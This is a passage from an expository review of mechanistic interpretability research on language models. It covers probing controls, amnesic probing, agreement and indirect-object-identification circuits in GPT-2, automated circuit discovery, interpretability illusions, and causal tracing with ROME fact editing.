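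Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because it can more easily identify each word there, which is a strong clue to part of speech, rather than because that layer represents grammar better.

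*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure's assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe and not from the representation. It tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make the probe the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes in stricter forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which patches of a model's hidden states would succeed. A state's position in the chain of reasoning partly predicts success, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat this control.

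### Removing a property

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a piece of information by deleting that information and measuring the model's performance again. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, a transformer trained to predict words from the words on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property and used a projection to remove the directions the probe relied on from the activations. They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

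The table gives results for the last layer in the setting where the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
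| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that always guessing the same answer would give, yet deleting the boundary information did no harm. Grammatical relations were the hardest property to predict, and deleting them did the most damage. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and effect on behaviour (a rank correlation of about 0.09 in absolute value, p = 0.871). With so few data points, though, even a correlation of 0.75 would not have been statistically significant. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a high probe score does not imply that the model uses the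 property.

Removal may damage more than the property in question. Deleting any large part of an activation is likely to hurt accuracy, and the deleted directions may carry other information that correlates with the property. The random-direction control in the last column addresses the first problem. To address the second, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy then returned to at least its original level for four of the six properties and came close for the finer parts of speech, which suggests that the missing property accounts for most of the harm.

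The reply works well for parts of speech, where removing random directions did far less damage than the procedure did. It is much weaker for grammatical relations, where the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Deleting that many at random was almost as harmful, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%. Elazar and colleagues also acknowledge that a retrained model might use the labels to compensate for losing unrelated information.

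A result of no effect also needs careful interpretation, because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find and tests one layer at a time. When the researchers hid the target word and intervened earlier in BERT, phrase boundaries mattered somewhat in the middle layers. None of the six properties was grammatical number, so the evidence that models use number for agreement comes from other interventions.

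### Agreement neurons in transformers

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, took up the question in GPT-2 and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They borrowed the method that Vig and colleagues had used for gender bias, but changed the number of the subject ("author" to "authors") instead of its gender. Let y be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. The total effect of the change is then

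total effect = 1 / (y_singular × y_plural) − 1.

If the right verb form is 40 times as likely as the wrong one after a singular subject and 50 times as likely after a plural one, the total effect is 40 × 50 − 1 = 1,999. In GPT-2, the average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed its subject, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. Putting an adverb between the subject and verb raised the average further, perhaps because adverbs signal that a verb is coming, but putting a phrase with another noun there lowered it.

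They then measured the indirect effect through one neuron at a time and compared the most influential 5% of neurons in each layer. When the verb directly followed its subject, the effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet showed only one. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement, which resembles the division between short-range and long-range units in the LSTM.

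Two profiles across layers are suggestive, but they do not show how the neurons connect. Some attention heads must also carry the subject's number forward to the point where the model predicts the verb, and the analysis does not identify them. When Finlayson and colleagues intervened on attention heads, they found no consistent pattern. Redundancy between heads could explain this, and they recommend that future work intervene on groups of components. Later circuit studies did trace heads that carry information forward in other tasks.

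### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, adapted Finlayson's sentences to build an account that included the connections between components. They worked on Pythia-70M, a very small transformer, and used features from sparse autoencoders as components instead of neurons. An autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, so they treated the remainder, called the error term, as another component.

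Patching every feature separately would take too long. Marks and colleagues estimated each effect from the slope of the output with respect to the feature:

estimated effect = slope × (patched value − original value)

If the slope is 0.4 and patching would lower a feature from 2.0 to 0.5, the estimated effect is 0.4 × (−1.5) = −0.6. To improve accuracy, they used slopes at ten points between the two values. They kept the features and error terms with large estimated effects and selected the connections between them in a similar way.

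They measured faithfulness by setting everything outside the circuit to its average:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's average preference for one verb form over the other, and "nothing" means that every component is set to its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes, counting both features and error terms, accounted for most of the model's performance on sentences not used to find the circuit. With neurons, it took about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's ability to do the task, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

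These figures make the features look somewhat better than they are. The researchers left the earliest layers out of the faithfulness test because components there mostly respond to particular words. An error term can also hold far more information than one neuron, so it is unfair to count each as a single node. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the error terms from the residual stream, so the named features are not enough on their own.

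For agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), they reduced the circuit to 86 nodes so that people could label them all. Some features detect the number of the main subject and directly promote matching verb forms. Others detect the boundary of the clause and move the subject's number to its end, where the model predicts the verb. Much of the same circuit handles prepositional phrases such as "near the cars". The circuit is easy to follow, but it leaves most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Its faithfulness is only 0.21, which means that if the full model preferred the right form by 5.0 and the fully ablated model by 0, this circuit would prefer it by 1.05.

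Marks and colleagues also used ablation to correct a classifier that had learned to guess a person's profession partly from gender. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession and removed them. The classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This is good evidence that the feature labels were useful for that classifier, but not that the agreement circuit is complete.

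Recent work has returned to the question of whether different constructions share components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that they do in large language models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) argues that causal studies of shared mechanisms have mostly worked at the token level and left attention heads largely unexplored, while probing studies have not verified that the components they identify affect behaviour. The choice of features over neurons is also open to dispute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes the opposing claim in its title. If that claim holds for agreement, the advantage that Marks and colleagues found for features would need another explanation.

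### Dating the case

In November 2016, Linzen and colleagues described units that track number. Giulianelli and colleagues reported the intervention 21 months later, in August 2018, and Lakretz and colleagues gave the component-level account in March 2019, 28 months after the original observation. Linzen's units, however, belonged to a network trained specifically on number. If the observation has to come from a language model, the count starts with the probes of August 2018, and the lags are zero and seven months.

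Tests of use took longer to appear for transformers. Interventions on individual neurons appeared in June 2021, and the feature circuits in March 2024, more than seven years after the first observation in an LSTM.

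## Indirect object identification in GPT-2

The agreement circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand accounts for only about a fifth of its model's preference for the right verb. Sixteen months earlier, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had described a circuit in GPT-2 small that accounts for much more of its model's behaviour on a different task. They call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The sentence names two people and then repeats one as the giver, so the recipient, or indirect object, must be the other.

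They scored each completion by its logit difference, in this case the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The average was 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which they built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). GPT-2 small favoured the right name in 99.3% of the sentences. This standard is lenient because the right name only has to score higher than the other name, and its average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, so the success rate probably depends a good deal on the prompts and the scoring.

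One can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out a version of this procedure.

### Path patching, one connection at a time

An attention head matches a query from the current position against a key from each earlier position. The better the match, the more attention that position receives, and the head passes on a value from the positions with the most attention. One head can therefore influence a later one through its queries, its keys or its values. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test these connections separately. The method needs a second prompt with the same template but three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to"), so that no name is the obvious answer. To test whether a sender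 head affects a receiver directly, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its value from the second prompt and hold every other attention head at its original value. Recompute the MLPs.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with that input inserted at the receiver, recompute everything after it, and measure the logit difference.

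Step 2 freezes the other heads, so the sender's change cannot reach the receiver through them. A large fall in the logit difference therefore means the direct connection matters.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and sorted the heads they found into seven classes. In the table, S stands for the repeated name ("John").

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first S to the next position |
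| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second S to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Send a similar signal by attending to the token after the first S |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from S |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when researchers remove the name movers |

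The name movers are heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero). Replacing their direct contribution to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference. Their average attention to the right name was 0.59. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the model's early representation of a name through each head's weights, as if the head had attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers did the reverse. The researchers speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its losses when it is wrong.

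Something must direct the name movers to "Mary" instead of "John". Path patching into their queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. When the researchers replaced this connection for all four at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which either signal could be reversed and the name could also be a random one. The results roughly fit a sum:

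logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when it matches the original sentence and −1 when it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 for a random name. Position matters more than the name because its coefficient is larger (2.31 versus 0.99). With the position reversed and the name intact, the formula predicts −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The formula's error averaged 7% of the normal logit difference. The position signal also appears to be relative. When the researchers patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after).

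The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads, which supply the S-inhibition heads' values. Earlier research had found that induction heads complete repeated patterns. If "A B" has occurred and A appears again, they raise the score of B. In this circuit, they unexpectedly help point to the first "John" instead. When the researchers patched in both groups' outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

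The account of the duplicate-token and induction heads is less secure, because Wang and colleagues say they ran out of time for some checks on how these heads work. They also left the MLPs unexplained. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on computation that the circuit diagram omits.

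### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads in the last layers had started to contribute more, and one negative name mover had begun to help. The researchers chose the eight heads with the largest new contributions and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers. The other four vary, and some attend to both names or mainly to "John".

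The name movers make the largest direct contribution to the right answer when the model runs normally, but this ablation alone would have suggested that they hardly matter, as in the toy network where either component was enough. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, led the model to compensate for missing parts, but they did not test this.

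### Three tests of the circuit

The backup heads show that a circuit can perform well and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore set three tests. F(C) is the average logit difference when the circuit C runs normally and every head outside it is set to its average value over sentences with three unrelated names. They computed these averages separately for each template, which removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. M is the full model, and C∖K is C without the heads in a set K.

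Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The difference was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance. Marks and colleagues calculate faithfulness differently, so this 87% is only roughly comparable with their 0.21.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C.

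In the toy network, either A or B is enough on its own. A circuit that contains only A scores 3.0, the same as the full network, so it is perfectly faithful. But with A removed from both, the circuit scores −1.0, while the network still scores 3.0 because it has B. The incompleteness score is the difference, 4.0, so the circuit fails the completeness test.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. The incompleteness scores were small. They then searched for damaging subsets by building them one head at a time. At each step, they took a random sample of heads and added the one whose removal changed the circuit's score most. This search found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious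 interpretation, so they show that the circuit is missing something but not what it is missing.

Minimality requires every head to contribute. For each head v, there should be some set K for which

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The set K exposes redundant parts, such as A in the toy network, whose removal has an effect only once B is gone. In GPT-2, the circuit without its four S-inhibition heads had a logit difference of 0.24. Restoring head 8.10 raised this to 1.01, so that head's minimality score is 0.77, or about 22% of the model's logit difference. Every head scored at least 1%, which is a low threshold, and some of the backup heads were only just above it.

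A comparison with a smaller circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. Wang and colleagues assembled 13 of the heads, without any backup or negative name movers, into a circuit that came within 0.1 of the full model, making it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. As they had hoped, the smaller circuit did worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But under the targeted search, which was the hardest test, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores, so the larger one had no clear advantage.

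The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have devised this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", a behavior their account does not cover.

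### Why the task allows strict tests

This behaviour is unusually easy to test. Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" reverses the right answer without changing any other token, so a difference between the two runs must come from the repeated name. All the names are single tokens, which keeps the positions aligned. The outcome is one number, so researchers can compare any two interventions on the same scale. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses the task partly for these reasons, and partly because a known circuit was available for comparison.

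The procedure was also explicit enough to give testable predictions, such as which heads should attend to which name. GPT-2 small has public weights and only 124 million parameters, so other researchers can repeat the main experiments in minutes. A photograph has no equivalent of swapping one token, which is one reason researchers have struggled to reach the same standard with vision-language models.

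The circuit explains only one kind of sentence in one old model. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found that a small set of heads again affected the output directly, but not all of these heads attended to the two names. So their account may not transfer even to the next size of GPT-2.

### Scrubbing and automated search

In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing, a stricter way to test an explanation. It replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. If performance falls, the explanation is incomplete or wrong. For example, if the S-inhibition heads transmitted only the position of the repeated name, their outputs would be interchangeable between sentences that have different names in the same positions. Wang and colleagues had in effect made this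 swap, and the logit difference fell by almost a third, from 3.55 to 2.45, so the position-only explanation must be wrong.

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards. For each connection, ACDC replaces the value passing along it with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection permanently. It measures the change with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

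On 50 IOI sentences from one template, an ACDC run took eight minutes on one graphics processor and kept nine heads. All nine belong to Wang's circuit, and together they can do the task. This is encouraging, but the confirmation is not fully independent, because Conmy also co-wrote the original study and ACDC relies on the same kind of patching.

The run missed the negative name movers. ACDC found them with a much lower threshold, but it also kept heads that are not in the published circuit. When the algorithm was set to maximise the logit difference, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold, probably because removing a head that lowers the score looks like an improvement. Conmy and colleagues point out that the published circuits are not a perfect standard, because the people who traced them may have included unnecessary connections and missed important ones.

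### How much the score depends on the ablation

Conmy and colleagues also measured how well ACDC separates connections in Wang's circuit from the rest, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.869 when it replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but only 0.539 when it replaced them with zeros. The model, task and target circuit were the same in both cases.

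Faithfulness has a similar problem. Conmy and colleagues rebuilt Wang's circuit as a set of 1,041 connections. On their sentences, its logit difference was 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, so the circuit recovered 79% of the difference instead of the 87% Wang reported. They used fewer sentences, cut connections instead of whole heads, and substituted corrupted values instead of averages, so it is hard to tell which change lowered the figure.

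Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores for published circuits, including this one, are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. A score such as 87% therefore reflects the ablation method as well as the circuit, and it means little unless the method is reported.

Two later projects tried to make such comparisons more rigorous. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned criteria much like Wang's into formal hypothesis tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) made IOI one of its standard tasks so that methods of finding circuits could be compared on the same models and data, though this comparison cannot show that the best-scoring circuit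 is the true one. The benchmark also compared methods of locating a single variable, such as the position signal, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons.

### Did patching create the pathway?

The earlier experiments identify the heads that carry the position signal, but not the direction in their activations that encodes it. Distributed alignment search looks for this direction by training a candidate until patching along it makes the model answer as if the two names had swapped places. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can pass this test even if the model does not normally use it.

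They illustrate this with a network that simply returns its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using variation in the first unit to activate the second. The third unit has not changed, so the patch only appears to have transferred the input.

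Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little. Because the patch is meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, they measured success by the fractional fall in the logit difference, 1 − patched/original. Values above 100% mean that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

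| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching a single direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output. The direction in the residual stream kept almost all of its effect. It lies where, according to the circuit, the position signal should pass from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, so the earlier work on heads helped to distinguish the plausible direction from the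 suspicious one.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it, so the method could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

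The objection has some force, because Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged in their original paper that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden units can turn the supposedly illusory direction into the real one. They argued that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. This is reasonable, but it assumes that those components are the right units for an explanation. The dispute barely affects Wang's circuit, which rests on patching whole heads, but it does weaken any claim that a direction is part of the mechanism just because patching it worked. That inference assumes that the patch has not activated a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list this among the assumptions that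 such studies, including Wang's, should state.

### Features for individual names

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied the same model and task with a sparse autoencoder. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher and deserves some caution, but its head-level results closely match Wang's. The clean and corrupted prompts contained different pairs of names. Restoring head 9.9 alone gave a patching score of 1.02, slightly more than the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 scored 0.32 and 0.11, while head 10.7 scored −0.54. Munigety calls head 10.7 a backup head, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a negative name mover, which fits the negative score better.

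Head 9.9 is therefore sufficient to restore the answer, but it is not necessary, since Wang found that ablating all three name movers barely reduced the model's performance.

Munigety then trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the residual stream at layer 9, at the position where the model must produce the name. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the answer and weakly active when it was the repeated name. Ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating fifteen of them together lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and 98.4% of answers were still correct.

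Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary, because the model has redundant pathways. The backup heads make this plausible, but the 98.4% is weaker evidence than it seems. The ten features the paper lists in detail belong to ten different names, so ablating the whole set probably removes only one or two relevant features from any prompt. The fifteen features also accounted for only 30.7% of the variance in the activation, compared with 99.7% for the complete autoencoder, which left the model plenty of other information to use. A harder test would remove everything in the activation that identifies one name.

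The most selective features were not the most influential. The feature for "Sid" was over 300 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but ablating it lowered the logit difference by only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" was about 19 times as active, and ablating it lowered the logit difference by 1.16. Across the ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56. With so few features, this is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so it is better evidence against a strong positive relationship than for a negative one.

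With the prompts reworded as "After John and Mary arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to", head 9.9 still scored 0.96 and the features were nearly as active as before. However, the average effect of ablating a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for "Sid" it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The reworded task was slightly harder for the model, but its logit difference fell only 14%, from 3.73 to 3.22, which is too small a drop to explain why the effects were halved. A feature can evidently remain a good indicator of the answer while the model relies on it less, so checking only that the features still fired would have missed the change.

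These numbers come from a small autoencoder trained on 2,000 sentences of a single form. A larger one trained on ordinary text might find features with more stable effects. The experiments took about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor, so other researchers could easily test this.

### Dating the case

Wang and colleagues published the observation, the interventions and the component-level account together in November 2022, so both lags are zero. This is partly because they started from a behaviour and used interventions to find the heads, so no one knew about name movers before testing them. Counting from the discovery of induction heads in 2021 would make the lag to the circuit about a year, but those heads are only one part of the circuit and do a different job here. Munigety observed and ablated the features for individual names much later, in May 2026, also in a single paper.

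## Factual recall: when an intervention works but does not settle the mechanism

In the IOI task, the model only has to pick out a name from the prompt. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it must get the answer from its weights, because the prompt does not contain it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where this happens in GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They found layers where they could rewrite individual facts, and took the success of the edits as confirmation that the model stored facts there. Later researchers agreed that the edits succeed but found that this is weak evidence of where the model had stored the fact.

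### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in which random noise corrupts the prompt. Researchers later adapted it to models that also take images. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it again, but add noise to the embeddings of the subject, the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer.
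3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer.
4. Measure how much of the answer's probability returns, and do the same for every other token and layer.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of the answer with that activation restored, minus the probability with noise alone. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar prompt for which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.401, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.400.

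Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there.

The activation at layer 15 includes everything that earlier layers have added, so this result alone does not show that layer 15 retrieves the fact. Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When they restored activations in the lowest layers but held the later MLPs at their noisy values, the effect disappeared. It did not disappear when they held attention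 at its noisy values instead. Information from the lowest layers therefore seems to need processing by the middle MLPs before it can help with the answer.

### Noise or another landmark

Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting the subject with noise to swapping it for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", on 145 pairs of prompts. Restoring the MLPs at the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

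One possible reason is that a swap preserves whatever the two landmarks share, such as being in a European city, whereas noise may remove that too. Noise also gives the model embeddings unlike any in its training, which may disrupt its normal processing. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of disruption in the IOI task. The name movers normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but noise on the repeated name split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered about half of the logit difference after noise and all of it after a swap.

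Two other choices also made the original effect look more concentrated. First, Meng and colleagues restored several adjacent MLPs at a time. For windows of three, five and ten layers, this gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, but then the result doesn't show that any one layer is responsible. The second choice was to measure effects by probability. With noise as the corruption, the effects at the last subject token added up to 1.74 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference, so on that measure the middle tokens mattered more.

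Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, but they do not claim that the results with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak. For factual recall, the evidence that middle MLPs are involved is better than the evidence for a narrow peak at one layer.

### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues then tested their hypothesis by changing weights. The first of an MLP's two weight matrices turns the input into a pattern of neuron activations, which they treat as a key, and the second turns that pattern into an output, which they treat as the value. If the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that includes "Seattle", a small change to the second matrix should make the same key retrieve "Paris".

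Their method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It computes the key k* by averaging the neuron activations at the last subject token over a set of texts that end with the subject. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces the second matrix W with

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

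where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. The new matrix returns exactly v* for the key k*. Other keys change in proportion to their overlap with k*. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and k* is (1, 0). If the edit changes the value for k* from 3 to 8, the value for (0.2, 1) rises by 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the value for (0, 1) stays the same.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

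| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred on paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME gives the best balance. When Meng and colleagues tried other layers and tokens, edits worked best at the last subject token, and those at layer 18 carried over best to paraphrases. This matched the tracing results fairly well, and they concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

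The scoring is somewhat lenient, because the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one. The average gap between the two probabilities was 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but only 62.7 on paraphrases. The paraphrases also kept the exact wording of the subject, which supplies the key. A prompt about "the tall tower Seattle built for its 1962 fair" might not activate the edited association, and these tests would not detect that failure.

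Edits also fail to update facts that follow from the new one. Meng and colleagues report that ROME works in one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle." A person who had changed their mind about one would change the other. *COMPKE*, a 2025 paper on complex questions about edited facts, still calls this area underexplored. An edited model may also generate false details that fit the edit. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL credited him with the first vaccine.

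### Does tracing identify the best layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Averages can agree even if tracing gives no useful information about any particular fact, for instance if the traced layer varies between facts but the best layer to edit is always the same. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4–9, the usual range for edits.

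For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and then used ROME to insert a false answer there. They scored the edit as

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises this from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Knowing which layer they had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score. Adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

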